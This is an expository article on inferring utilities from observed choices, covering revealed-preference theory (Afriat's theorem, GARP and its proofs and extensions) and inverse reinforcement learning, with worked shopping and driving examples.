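# Inferring a utility from behaviour: revealed-preference theorems and inverse reinforcement learning

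## What does it mean to say that behaviour reveals a utility?

In both revealed-preference theory, a branch of economics, and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an observer sees what an agent does and looks for a utility, a numerical score for outcomes, that the behaviour would maximise. For example, the observer might record the prices and the contents of a shopper's basket on each visit, or the traffic and the turns a driver takes to work each day, without asking either of them any questions. If the baskets are the best the shopper's money could buy by some fixed standard, or the turns minimise some running total of delay, tolls and risk, the observer can use that standard to summarise the behaviour. The observer can also use it to guess what the shopper would buy at new prices or where the driver would go if a bridge closed.

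The two cases need different mathematics because the shopper chooses once from a list of affordable baskets, while each turn the driver takes determines which turns are available next.

### Choosing from a budget

Economists begin with a preference relation, which ranks options by "at least as good as". The ranking is complete, so it covers every pair of options, and transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A utility function U assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, in which case any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good utility. It is cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps matter too, in which case only the unit and zero point can be changed, as with temperature scales. The shopper's utility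 is ordinal because any transformation that keeps the order leaves the same option ranked highest.

Write x for a bundle, a list of the quantities of each good, and p for the list of prices, so that p·x is what the bundle costs. The budget set at prices p and income m contains every bundle with p·x ≤ m. A data set is a finite list of observations (pᵗ, xᵗ), one for each visit t. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the standard definition of a fit: U rationalises the data if, for every visit t and every bundle z,

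pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·z implies U(xᵗ) ≥ U(z).

Nothing the shopper could have had for the same money scores higher than what she took.

This definition alone excludes no behaviour, because a utility that gives every bundle the same number makes every choice optimal and so rationalises every data set. Economists therefore require non-satiation: near every bundle there is another that the shopper strictly prefers. Under this condition, a purchase can reveal a strict preference. Suppose she bought x when z was strictly cheaper. Some bundle close to z is strictly better than z and was still affordable. She chose x over that bundle, so x is at least as good as it, and therefore strictly better than z.

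Her choices can therefore contradict each other. Suppose that on Monday a loaf costs 2 and a litre of milk costs 1, and she buys four loaves and one litre for 9. On Friday the prices have swapped, and she buys one loaf and four litres, again for 9. Friday's basket would have cost only 6 on Monday, so Monday's choice implies that Monday's basket is strictly better. Monday's basket would have cost only 6 on Friday, so Friday's choice implies the opposite. No non-satiated utility is consistent with both choices.

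A utility is monotone if having more of every good always gives a higher score. It is concave if a blend of two bundles scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores, that is, U(αx + (1−α)z) ≥ αU(x) + (1−α)U(z) for every α between 0 and 1. Concavity is the usual way to express diminishing returns, where the fifth loaf adds no more to the score than the fourth.

### Choosing over time

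The standard model for the driver is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work on it by economists and computer scientists, who use the same ingredients. At each step the agent is in a state s (where the car is, how heavy the traffic is) and chooses an action a (left, right, straight on). Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) say how likely each next state s′ is. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent gains at each step; a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

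A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state. Its value from a starting state s is the expected discounted total,

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

and V(s), without the subscript, is the highest value that any policy can reach from s. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who founded dynamic programming in the 1950s, characterised V by an equation that refers only one step ahead:

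V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The expression in brackets is the action value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in state s and acts optimally from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state. Because γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Any guess for V gets closer to that solution each time we replace it with the right-hand side computed from it.

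An observer cannot read rewards directly off choices, because choices also depend on later rewards. Let the reward for each stretch of road be minus the minutes it takes, with γ = 0.9. The ring road has two stretches of 9 minutes each, so its Q is −9 − 0.9 × 9 = −17.1. The short cut takes 1 minute to the next junction and then, with equal chances, 36 minutes in a jam or 4 on a clear road, so its Q is −1 − 0.9 × 20 = −19. The driver therefore takes the ring road, although the short cut has a much higher reward over the first stretch. An observer who ignored later rewards might conclude that the driver values ring roads for their own sake.

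The same example shows that a reward is not ordinal. Replacing each number of minutes with its square root keeps every stretch in the same order, but the ring road now scores −3 − 0.9 × 3 = −5.7 and the short cut −1 − 0.9 × 4 = −4.6, so the driver switches. Agents in this model add rewards up and average them over possible outcomes, so the sizes of the differences between rewards matter. Multiplying all rewards by one positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every step in a process that never ends.

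### Optimal, and nearly optimal

A shopper's choice is optimal for a given utility if no affordable bundle has higher utility. Real shoppers make mistakes, which economists usually measure by the share of the budget that must have been wasted for the purchases to be consistent with maximising a utility. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), the economist Hal Varian computed an index of this general sort for 38 consumers and reported that their behaviour was very close to optimal.

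A policy is optimal if its value equals V(s) from every state, and nearly optimal if it falls only a little short. This is awkward for anyone with data. An exactly optimal policy will, ties apart, choose the same action every time in the same state, and one driver who turns left on Tuesday and right on Wednesday in identical conditions would refute the whole model. Researchers in both fields therefore let choice be probabilistic, most often through the softmax rule,

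π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where a Bellman equation adjusted for the randomness supplies the Q. With σ close to 0 the agent almost always takes the best action; with a very large σ it chooses almost evenly among them all.

Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields derive this formula from different assumptions about the agent. Economists assume that the driver optimises perfectly but uses information the observer lacks, such as having a child to drop off, so the choices only look random to the observer. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. One can also read the formula as a model of error. All three interpretations fit the choice data equally well, so the observer cannot tell from a good softmax fit whether the agent makes mistakes.

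### Whether a utility exists, and which one it is

An observer might want to establish whether any utility of a stated kind fits the behaviour (existence) and which utility it is (recovery). These questions are easily confused, which causes a good deal of confusion about what behaviour "reveals".

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, separates two questions with a military example. A drone flies past a hostile radar that may adapt its signals to make the best use of limited resources. The drone's manoeuvres correspond to prices and the radar's responses to baskets of goods. The drone's operators first want to know whether the radar is maximising a utility. If it is, they want to estimate that utility so they can predict the radar's next response. If a utility fits the data, so does any order-preserving transformation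 of it, so Krishnamurthy considers a single best estimate useless here and reports a set of utilities instead.

Existence and uniqueness also require different evidence. A finite list of purchases can settle whether a utility exists. *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2006) treats uniqueness separately and has to assume much more, namely that the observer sees choices from an ever denser collection of budget sets and, where several bundles tie for best, learns all of them. Without the second assumption, the observer couldn't distinguish someone who prefers tea to coffee from someone who is indifferent but always happens to take tea.

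In sequential problems, without further restrictions, a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal trivially exists, because every policy is optimal if every action in every state has the same reward. Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is optimising and focuses on the hard problem of recovering the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy does not determine the reward. Neither proving that a utility exists nor recovering it settles whether it corresponds to anything in the agent's mind.

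### Economists and demand

By the 1930s economists had largely given up on measuring utility. Vilfredo Pareto had replaced it with a scale of preferences, which seemed to be all the theory of demand needed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson objected that even this analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed stating the axioms in terms of purchases. His weak axiom forbids a consumer who has chosen one bundle over another to reverse that choice when both are again affordable. The economist Alan Isaac stresses in his lecture notes how much Samuelson wanted to do without utility, though by 1947 Samuelson accepted that the two approaches could complement each other.

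Houthakker observed in 1950 that the weak axiom guarantees a utility function of the customary type only in the unrealistic case of two goods. His strong axiom also rules out longer cycles of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. He showed that demand obeys the strong axiom exactly when well-behaved preferences could have generated that demand.

As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, both men assumed that the observer knows the entire demand function, that is, what the consumer would buy at every price and income. Nobody has such data. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases, proved when a utility can rationalise it, and showed how to construct one. In 1982 Varian gave the condition its present name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and supplied a fast algorithm for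 checking it, which allowed economists to test real budgets. A programme that began as an attempt to remove utility from demand theory had thus produced a way to construct utilities from purchase data. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, warns against treating this work as one theory and describes a family of theories that differ sharply.

### Engineers, forecasters and machine trainers

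The other tradition began with controllers. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a method for designing them, which *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) describes. The designer writes down a quadratic cost, which penalises both deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them. The control law that minimises this cost multiplies the measured state by a table of gains, which are constant if the system does not change and the horizon is long, and otherwise vary with time. Others were already thinking about the inverse of such problems, among them Kalaba and Bellman (1963) in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. In 1964 Kalman asked, for his own setting, whether a given control law is optimal for some quadratic cost. Such a cost shows a designer the trade-off that the law makes between error and effort.

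To make forecasts, John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which engines to replace. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) uses ten years of records on 104 buses to infer the costs under which Zurcher's decisions would be optimal. Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual problem. Zurcher replaced engines earlier on the newer buses, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more. One explanation, based on the fitted model, is that he behaved as though monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by only $1.70 on an older group.

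Rust wanted to predict how many engines the company would replace if their price changed. Prices had hardly moved in the past, so he could not predict this by fitting a curve to past purchases. He compared his model with one in which Zurcher ignores the future. At $4,343, the actual cost of parts for the older group, the two models predicted the same demand. The short-sighted model predicted more replacements than Rust's at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. Two models of what a person is minimising can make the same predictions for every situation he has faced so far and different predictions for new ones.

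In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. This works well when someone can state the reward, as in chess, but it is much less clear what reward to give a robot that should scramble an egg. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed extracting the reward from observed optimal behaviour, either to pass on a skill to a machine or to find out what a natural system is optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used driving as its example of a task where it is hard to write down how the different aims should trade off. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that has since applied the approach to real roads. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

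How much of the reward an observer must recover depends on what it will be used for. Any reward that produces the same turns is enough to copy a driver on familiar roads. But predicting how the driver will respond to a new toll or a closed bridge requires a reward that stays correct when the environment changes, as Cao and colleagues stress.

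## When can choices from budgets be explained by a utility?

Two baskets can contradict each other, as the loaves and the milk showed, but a longer list of purchases can contain a contradiction even when no two of its baskets contradict each other. Afriat's condition therefore applies to the list as a whole.

Some notation shortens the argument. Superscripts number the visits and are not powers. Write

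d(t, s) = pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

for how much more the basket of visit s would have cost at visit t than the basket the shopper actually bought then. If d(t, s) ≤ 0, she could have afforded xˢ when she bought xᵗ. Economists then call xᵗ revealed preferred to xˢ and write xᵗ R xˢ. If d(t, s) < 0, buying xˢ would have left her money to spare, so they call xᵗ strictly revealed preferred to xˢ and write xᵗ P xˢ. For any non-satiated utility U that rationalises the data, xᵗ R xˢ implies U(xᵗ) ≥ U(xˢ), and xᵗ P xˢ implies U(xᵗ) > U(xˢ).

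### Three axioms

A cycle is a chain of revealed preferences that returns to its start, such as x¹ R x² R x³ R x¹. The weak, strong and generalised axioms (WARP, SARP and GARP) each forbid some cycles, and *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) states them side by side as variants of one condition:

| Axiom | Length of cycle | Which cycles it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| WARP | two visits | those between two different bundles |
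| SARP | any | those whose bundles are not all the same |
| GARP | any | those with at least one strict preference |

SARP is the most demanding of the three. Suppose that bread and milk both cost 1, and a shopper buys two loaves and one litre one day, then one loaf and two litres the next. She could afford each basket when she bought the other, so each is revealed preferred to the other. SARP and WARP forbid such a cycle between different baskets. GARP allows it because both baskets cost 3, so neither preference is strict and she may be indifferent between them.

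Dziewulski and colleagues use a weaker version of WARP. It applies GARP only to pairs, so no two visits can have both xᵗ R xˢ and xˢ P xᵗ. From here on, a "pairwise violation" means a pair of visits that breaks this weaker version.

### Why pairs are not enough

Suppose there are three goods and the shopper buys one unit of a single good on each visit: (1,0,0) at prices (2,1,3), then (0,1,0) at prices (3,2,1), then (0,0,1) at prices (1,3,2). She spends 2 each time, while one of the other goods costs 1 and the other costs 3. Each choice therefore reveals a strict preference for the good she buys over the cheaper alternative, and nothing about the more expensive one. Across the three visits, she strictly prefers the first good to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

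No two of these purchases conflict, because for each pair, both bundles were affordable on only one of the two visits. But all three together form a cycle of strict preferences, so no non-satiated utility can rationalise them.

Rose proved in 1958 that, with only two goods, a list of purchases with no pairwise violations has no violations involving three or more purchases either. The case of three bundles shows why. Suppose they form a cycle, and let y be the bundle whose ratio of bread to milk lies between those of the other two. Let x be the bundle before y in the cycle and z the one after it. Draw the straight line segment from x to z.

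If y lies below this segment, then when she bought z she could afford both z and x, so she could afford y with money to spare. But she bought y when z was affordable, so y and z are a pairwise violation. If y lies above the segment, then when she bought x she could afford both x and y, so she could afford z with money to spare. But she bought z when x was affordable, so x and z are a pairwise violation. A similar argument works if y lies exactly on the segment. With three goods there may be no bundle "between" the other two, as when each bundle consists of a different good.

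### Afriat's theorem

For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some non-satiated preference relation rationalises the list.
2. The list satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each for every visit, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ d(t, s) for all visits t and s.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the list.

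The inequalities in statement 3 are the Afriat inequalities. Krishnamurthy motivates them with a smooth concave utility. At the shopper's best affordable basket xᵗ, the slopes of U are proportional to the prices, so they equal λᵗpᵗ for some positive λᵗ. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and therefore

U(xˢ) ≤ U(xᵗ) + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

This is the Afriat inequality with uᵗ = U(xᵗ). The number λᵗ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have given her on visit t. The theorem itself does not assume that the shopper's utility is smooth or concave, or even that she has one.

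Three visits will serve as an example. The first number in each bracket refers to bread and the second to milk.

| Visit | Prices | Bought | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) | Cost of (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2) | (4,1) | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | (2,1) | (1,4) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | (1,1) | (2,1) | 5 | 5 | 3 |

On the first visit she could have bought (2,1) for 4 instead of spending 6, so d(1,3) = −2. On the second visit, d(2,3) = −1. All other differences between distinct visits are positive: d(1,2) = d(2,1) = 3 and d(3,1) = d(3,2) = 2. She therefore reveals only that she strictly prefers (4,1) and (1,4) to (2,1). These preferences contain no cycle, so GARP holds.

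Setting u = (2, 2, 0) and every λ to 1 satisfies the Afriat inequalities. For example, u³ ≤ u¹ + d(1,3) becomes 0 ≤ 2 − 2, and u¹ ≤ u³ + d(3,1) becomes 2 ≤ 0 + 2.

### The easy steps and the construction of U

Statement 4 implies statement 1 because a strictly increasing utility ranks bundles and is never satiated. Statement 1 implies GARP because preferences are transitive, so a forbidden cycle in the purchases would make some bundle strictly better than itself.

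To get from the inequalities to a utility, Afriat defined

U(x) = minₜ [ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) ].

Each expression in brackets defines a flat surface that rises as the amount of any good increases, and U(x) is the height of the lowest surface at x. U is continuous, concave and strictly increasing because it is the minimum of finitely many such surfaces.

We still need to check that U rationalises the purchases. At xᵗ, the expression for visit t equals uᵗ, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other expression is lower, so U(xᵗ) = uᵗ. Take any bundle y that she could have afforded on visit t. Since pᵗ·(y − xᵗ) ≤ 0, the expression for visit t is at most uᵗ at y. U(y) is the minimum of all the expressions at y, so U(y) ≤ uᵗ = U(xᵗ).

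In the example, with a loaves and b litres of milk, the construction gives

U(a, b) = min[ a + 2b − 4, 2a + b − 4, a + b − 3 ].

U is the smallest of the three expressions. At (4,1) they are 2, 5 and 2, so U = 2. At (1,4) they are 5, 2 and 2, so U = 2. At (2,1) they are 0, 1 and 0, so U = 0. The first visit's budget, a + 2b ≤ 6, keeps the first expression at or below 2, so no affordable bundle has a higher U than (4,1). On the second visit, 2a + b ≤ 6 keeps the second expression at or below 2, so no affordable bundle has a higher U than (1,4). On the third, a + b ≤ 3 keeps the third expression at or below 0, so no affordable bundle has a higher U than (2,1).

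In *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) warn against drawing strong conclusions from this U, since other solutions to the same inequalities can rank the baskets differently.

### From GARP to the inequalities

The difficult step that remains is to construct numbers uᵗ and λᵗ using only the fact that there are no forbidden cycles. Dziewulski and colleagues do this by sorting the visits into tiers and working down from the top.

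Visit s ranks above visit t if a chain of revealed preferences leads from xˢ to xᵗ and none leads back. Visits with none above them form the top tier, tier 1. Any other visit's tier is the number of visits, counting itself, in the longest sequence that ends at it and in which each visit ranks above the next.

First, every basket from a higher tier cost more at visit t than she spent. If she could have afforded such a basket xˢ, then xᵗ would be revealed preferred to xˢ, and s would be in the same tier as t or a lower one.

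Second, no basket from the same tier as xᵗ cost less at visit t than she spent. If some xˢ in that tier did, then xᵗ P xˢ. Since t and s share a tier, t cannot rank above s, so some chain must lead from xˢ back to xᵗ. Together with xᵗ P xˢ, that chain forms a cycle that violates GARP.

Now set u = 0 and λ = 1 throughout the top tier, and treat the lower tiers in order. All visits in a tier receive the same u, the largest number that exceeds neither 0 nor any of the values uˢ + λˢ d(s, t), where s is in a higher tier and t in the present one. Then set

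λᵗ = the largest of 1 and the ratios (uˢ − uᵗ) / d(t, s), for all s in higher tiers.

The first fact guarantees that none of these ratios divides by zero or a negative number.

To finish the proof, we check that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ d(t, s) in every case. If t is in a higher tier than s, the inequality holds by the choice of uˢ. If they share a tier, it holds because uˢ = uᵗ and, by the second fact, d(t, s) is not negative. If t is in a lower tier than s, it holds by the choice of λᵗ.

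In the example, the first two visits form the top tier, so u¹ = u² = 0 and λ¹ = λ² = 1. For the third visit, u³ is the smallest of 0, 0 − 2 and 0 − 1, which is −2. Both ratios are 2/2, so λ³ = 1. Adding 2 to every u leaves the inequalities unchanged and gives the numbers used above, (2, 2, 0).

Most of the difficulty comes from ties, where the basket from one visit would have cost, at another visit's prices, exactly what the shopper spent on that other visit. Fostel and colleagues note that Afriat's own proof is correct only when there are no ties. In that case one can add the visits one at a time, each time choosing u low enough and then λ large enough. But if some d(t, s) is zero, raising λᵗ does not change the inequality between t and s. Diewert and Varian later gave proofs that cover ties by treating groups of tied visits together, and Fostel and colleagues found one that still adds a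 single visit at a time.

Their second proof uses linear programming and a graph with an arrow from each visit t to each visit s, labelled d(t, s). If the Afriat inequalities had no solution, the duality theorem of linear programming would give each arrow a nonnegative weight such that the weight entering each visit equals the weight leaving it, the weighted labels on the arrows leaving each visit add up to zero or less, and for at least one visit they add up to less than zero. These properties still hold after we cancel every loop of positive-weight arrows whose labels are all zero. From a visit with a negative total, we can follow a positive-weight arrow with a negative label. Weight enters the next visit, so weight also leaves it, and at least one positive-weight arrow out has a label of zero or less. If we keep following such arrows, we eventually return to a visit and complete a loop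 with no positive labels. At least one of its labels is negative, because we cancelled the all-zero loops, and GARP forbids such a loop. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) proves the same step geometrically, by showing that two convex sets do not meet.

If we add the Afriat inequalities round any loop of arrows, the u's cancel, and the sum of the terms λᵗ d(t, s) must be at least zero. GARP doesn't guarantee that the labels d(t, s) themselves have a nonnegative sum. Suppose the third shop in the example quotes its prices in a currency worth twice as much, so that they become (½, ½). Her revealed preferences don't change, but d(3,1) is now 1, and the loop from visit 1 to visit 3 and back adds up to −2 + 1 = −1. Setting λ³ = 2 converts the money back, and the sum becomes −2 + 2 = 0. Afriat's theorem says that whenever GARP holds, some set of conversion rates λᵗ removes every negative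 loop.

### Why concavity comes free

GARP is a condition on cycles and includes no requirement of diminishing returns, but any finite list of purchases that satisfies it can be explained by a concave utility. A finite record of purchases at fixed unit prices therefore cannot refute concavity, continuity or the assumption that more is better.

This is partly because choices from linear budgets can fail to reveal a dislike of mixtures. A shopper with the utility a² + b² would rather have all bread or all milk than a mixture, so she always spends her whole budget on the cheaper good. Someone with the concave utility a + b does the same, except that when the prices are equal he is indifferent between all the ways of spending his budget. The two utilities rank mixtures differently, but the first shopper wouldn't buy a mixture at any prices, so her choices don't show the difference. In 1950 Samuelson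 described points that are never chosen at any prices as "shrouded in eternal darkness".

The other part of the explanation is that utility is ordinal, so only the order of the scores matters. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) illustrates this with a consumer who prefers (4,1) to (2,2) and (2,2) to (2,1), and who bought (2,2) at prices (2,2). The average of the best and worst bundles, (3,1), cost 8, the same as (2,2), so (2,2) must score at least as high as (3,1). Under a concave utility, (3,1) scores at least the average of the scores of (4,1) and (2,1), so (2,2) must too. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 for (4,1), (2,2) and (2,1) would break this rule, because the average of 10 and 0 is 5. But the observer can replace them with ¾, ½ and 0, which are in the same order and satisfy the rule, because the average of ¾ and 0 is ⅜.

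Polisson and Renou prove that this always works for a finite list, by choosing scores whose gaps shrink fast enough from the worst bundle to the best. They also point out that it stops working if a theory needs a cardinal utility, as expected utility theory does for choices between gambles, because the ratios of the gaps are then fixed. Concavity is then a separate hypothesis that data can reject.

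### Two ways to run the test

Checking GARP cycle by cycle is impractical, since the number of cycles grows exponentially with the number of visits N. Varian's method instead computes the transitive closure, which records whether any chain leads from one visit to another. It starts with an N-by-N table and ticks the cell (t, s) if xᵗ R xˢ. It then takes each visit k in turn and ticks (t, s) whenever (t, k) and (k, s) both have ticks. After about N³ simple operations, or a million for a hundred visits, the table shows which visits are linked by a chain. The list violates GARP exactly when some cell (t, s) has a tick and d(s, t) < 0.

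In the three-visit example, the only ticks off the diagonal are (1,3) and (2,3), and the procedure adds none. Both d(3,1) and d(3,2) are positive, so the list passes. For the bundles of single goods, the initial ticks are (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1). The procedure adds (1,3), and d(3,1) = 1 − 2 = −1, so the list fails.

Alternatively, one can give the Afriat inequalities to a linear-programming solver. There are 2N unknowns and about N² inequalities, with nothing to maximise or minimise. Solvers do not accept the strict condition λᵗ > 0, but multiplying every u and λ by the same positive number preserves the inequalities, so one can require λᵗ ≥ 1 instead. The solver either returns values of u and λ, which give a utility, or reports that no solution exists. Fostel and colleagues consider this slow compared with the closure method, and their one-visit-at-a-time proof also finds the u's and λ's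 in about N³ steps.

Both tests return only a pass or a fail, so economists use measures such as the critical cost efficiency index to say how serious a failure is.

### What survives when the assumptions change

Afriat's theorem assumes a finite list of observed choices, fixed prices per unit, and goods that can be bought in any quantity. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions. In most cases, some version of GARP is still the right test, but the utility loses one or more of its convenient properties.

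**Infinitely many choices.** *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny, 2014) proved that GARP remains necessary and sufficient when the list of choices is infinite, for example when it contains a choice for every price and income. So if a demand function is inconsistent with utility maximisation, some finite set of choices from it violates GARP.

Reny's utility does not use the multipliers λ. It scores a bundle x using chains of purchases in which the shopper could have afforded x at the first purchase, the first basket at the second purchase, and so on. A chain's total is the money that these substitutions would have saved. The utility of x is minus the largest total over all such chains, and GARP ensures that going round a loop adds nothing to the total. In the three-visit example, (2,1) scores −2 because the shopper could have saved 2 by buying it on the first visit,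 while (4,1) and (1,4) score 0. A separate increasing function gives a score between 0 and 1 to bundles that the shopper could not have afforded at any purchase. A limiting argument extends the construction from finite lists of purchases to infinite ones.

The resulting utility is increasing, and it is quasiconcave, meaning that a blend of two bundles never has lower utility than the worse of the two. It need not be continuous or concave, and Reny gives examples of choices that no continuous utility, or no concave one, can rationalise. One example uses the utility b + √(a + b²), whose indifference curves are straight lines with different slopes. If the list contains every bundle, each bought at prices that match the slope of the indifference line through it, no concave utility rationalises the list. *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* (2025) uses convex analysis to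 study the infinite case and treats Afriat's theorem as the finite version of a more general problem.

**Prices that depend on quantity.** A shopper may face bulk discounts, surcharges or rationing. Let gᵗ(x) be the amount by which bundle x would have exceeded her spending on visit t, with gᵗ(xᵗ) = 0. Forges and Minelli proved that if each gᵗ is continuous and increasing, Afriat's theorem still holds with gᵗ(xˢ) in place of d(t, s), except that the utility may no longer be concave. Krishnamurthy uses this version for radars, whose limits on tracking accuracy are not linear. The theorem also covers several constraints at once, such as money and time, because taking the largest overshoot combines them into one constraint.

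Concavity can fail because a budget that bulges outward may include the midpoint of two bundles but neither bundle. Suppose that on the third visit steeply rising unit prices had left (2.9, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) affordable but neither (4,1) nor (1,4), and the shopper had bought (2.9, 0). At the prices of the first two visits this bundle would have cost 2.9 and 5.8, less than the 6 she spent each time, so it ranks strictly below both (4,1) and (1,4). It also ranks at least as high as their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5). GARP holds, but every utility that fits must assign the midpoint a lower value than either bundle, so none is quasiconcave, let alone concave. Bulk discounts don't cause this problem, because if each gᵗ is concave, the utility that Forges and Minelli construct is concave too.

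When goods come in whole units, a shopper who maximises a sensible utility can still violate GARP. *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space* (Polisson and Quah, 2012) gives an example in which a consumer buys (1,2) at prices (4,3), for 10, when (2,0) would have cost 8. Later the consumer buys (2,0) at prices (5,2), again for 10, when (1,2) would have cost 9. These choices violate GARP, but a strictly increasing utility that gives the two bundles equal scores can rationalise both. The usual argument fails because the consumer could not have used the leftover money to buy a slightly larger version of the cheaper bundle. Adding even one unit of the cheaper good would have brought its cost to 11 on either occasion.

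GARP becomes necessary again if the consumer can spend money on some divisible good outside the study, such as petrol, whose quantity doesn't affect how the consumer ranks the goods inside the study. The consumer would then never pay more than necessary for a given score, because the money saved could buy more petrol. The observer doesn't need to know the price of the petrol or the quantity bought. Assuming that such a good exists is reasonable for ordinary household data. In a laboratory where subjects cannot keep or spend what they save, a violation proves inconsistency only if the budgets include something better than the cheaper bundle.

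**Choices that are not bundles.** In 1966 Richter considered choices from arbitrary sets, without goods or prices. The observer knows every option the agent finds acceptable in each set, and looks for one preference relation under which these are exactly the best options. The notation x R y means that the agent accepted x when y was available, and x P y means that the agent also rejected y. Richter proved that such a preference relation exists exactly when no chain of R's leads from x to y with y P x, a condition he called the congruence axiom. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) shows that under extra conditions on the choice sets, the same axiom also yields a convex preference relation, under which a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of the two.

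Often the observer sees only one choice from each set and can't assume that the agent rejected the rest. Without some other restriction, indifference between all options would explain any choices. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, let the observer supply a dominance order, which says that some options are better than others for anyone. For bundles this could be "more of every good"; for gambles it could be "at least as good a chance of exceeding any given sum". A choice counts as revealed preferred to everything that an available option dominates. The version of GARP built on these comparisons holds exactly when some preference relation both respects the dominance order and rationalises the choices. With finitely many choices from suitably well-behaved sets, a continuous utility exists as well. Their proof shows that the preference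 relation exists without constructing it, and doesn't address whether the utility is concave.

The added order can make a test much stricter. Dziewulski and colleagues consider someone who buys claims that pay out on heads or tails of a fair coin. A unit paid on heads costs 2 and a unit paid on tails costs 1, and the person buys one unit on heads. A single purchase cannot violate ordinary GARP. But the same money would have bought two units on tails, which offer the same chance of winning 2 instead of 1, so no preference relation that respects the dominance order can explain this choice.

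**Unique and smooth demand.** The utility in Afriat's theorem may leave ties. In the three-visit example, it gives (6,0) and (4,1) the same score, and both cost 6 on the first visit. For a utility under which every budget has a single best bundle, the condition is SARP instead of GARP, as Matzkin and Richter (1991) and Lee and Wong (2005) established. The Afriat inequalities must then be strict between different bundles. In the example, u = (3, 3, 0) with λ = (1, 1, 2) satisfies them. Subtracting a small curved term from each flat surface then gives a strictly concave utility that still fits the choices.

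A differentiable utility requires slightly more than SARP. If the shopper bought the same basket at two different sets of relative prices, her indifference curve would have to touch two budget lines of different slopes at one point, so it would have a kink there. Chiappori and Rochet (1987) showed that a smooth utility can explain choices that satisfy SARP if the shopper never buys the same basket at different relative prices.

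## How much does passing the consistency test show?

When a list of purchases passes GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility rationalises it. Usually many utilities do, and they can rank the baskets differently. In the three-visit example, the shopper bought (4,1), (1,4) and (2,1). The numbers u = (2, 1.5, 0) with every λ equal to 1 satisfy the Afriat inequalities, and so do u = (1, 2, 0) with λ = (0.5, 1, 1). The first solution ranks (4,1) above (1,4), and the second reverses that order. Her purchases are consistent with both because she never bought either basket when she could have afforded the other.

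The two solutions imply different behaviour, so they are not just relabellings of one ordinal utility. Suppose bread and milk both cost 1 at a new shop, and the shopper has 5 to spend. Under the utility that Afriat's construction builds from the first solution, her best baskets contain between 1½ and 4 loaves, and she spends the rest on milk. Under the utility from the second, they contain between 1 and 2 loaves. If an observer reports whichever solution the software finds first as "her utility", the result depends partly on the software. Rewards in sequential problems have a similar ambiguity.

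### What the purchases do settle

Varian responded in 1982 by looking for what all the fitting utilities have in common. To forecast a purchase, the observer adds each affordable basket to the list, one at a time, and keeps the baskets that still let the list pass GARP. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) illustrates the method with two observations, and the method works the same way for the new shop.

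With 5 to spend there, she could buy (4,1) or (1,4), so whatever she buys is at least as good as both. Suppose she bought 4½ loaves and half a litre. That basket would have cost 5.50 on the first visit, when she spent 6 on (4,1) instead, so (4,1) must be strictly better, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out any basket with more than four loaves, and the second visit similarly rules out any with fewer than one. Every basket with 1 to 4 loaves passes the test, so the forecast is that she will buy between 1 and 4 loaves.

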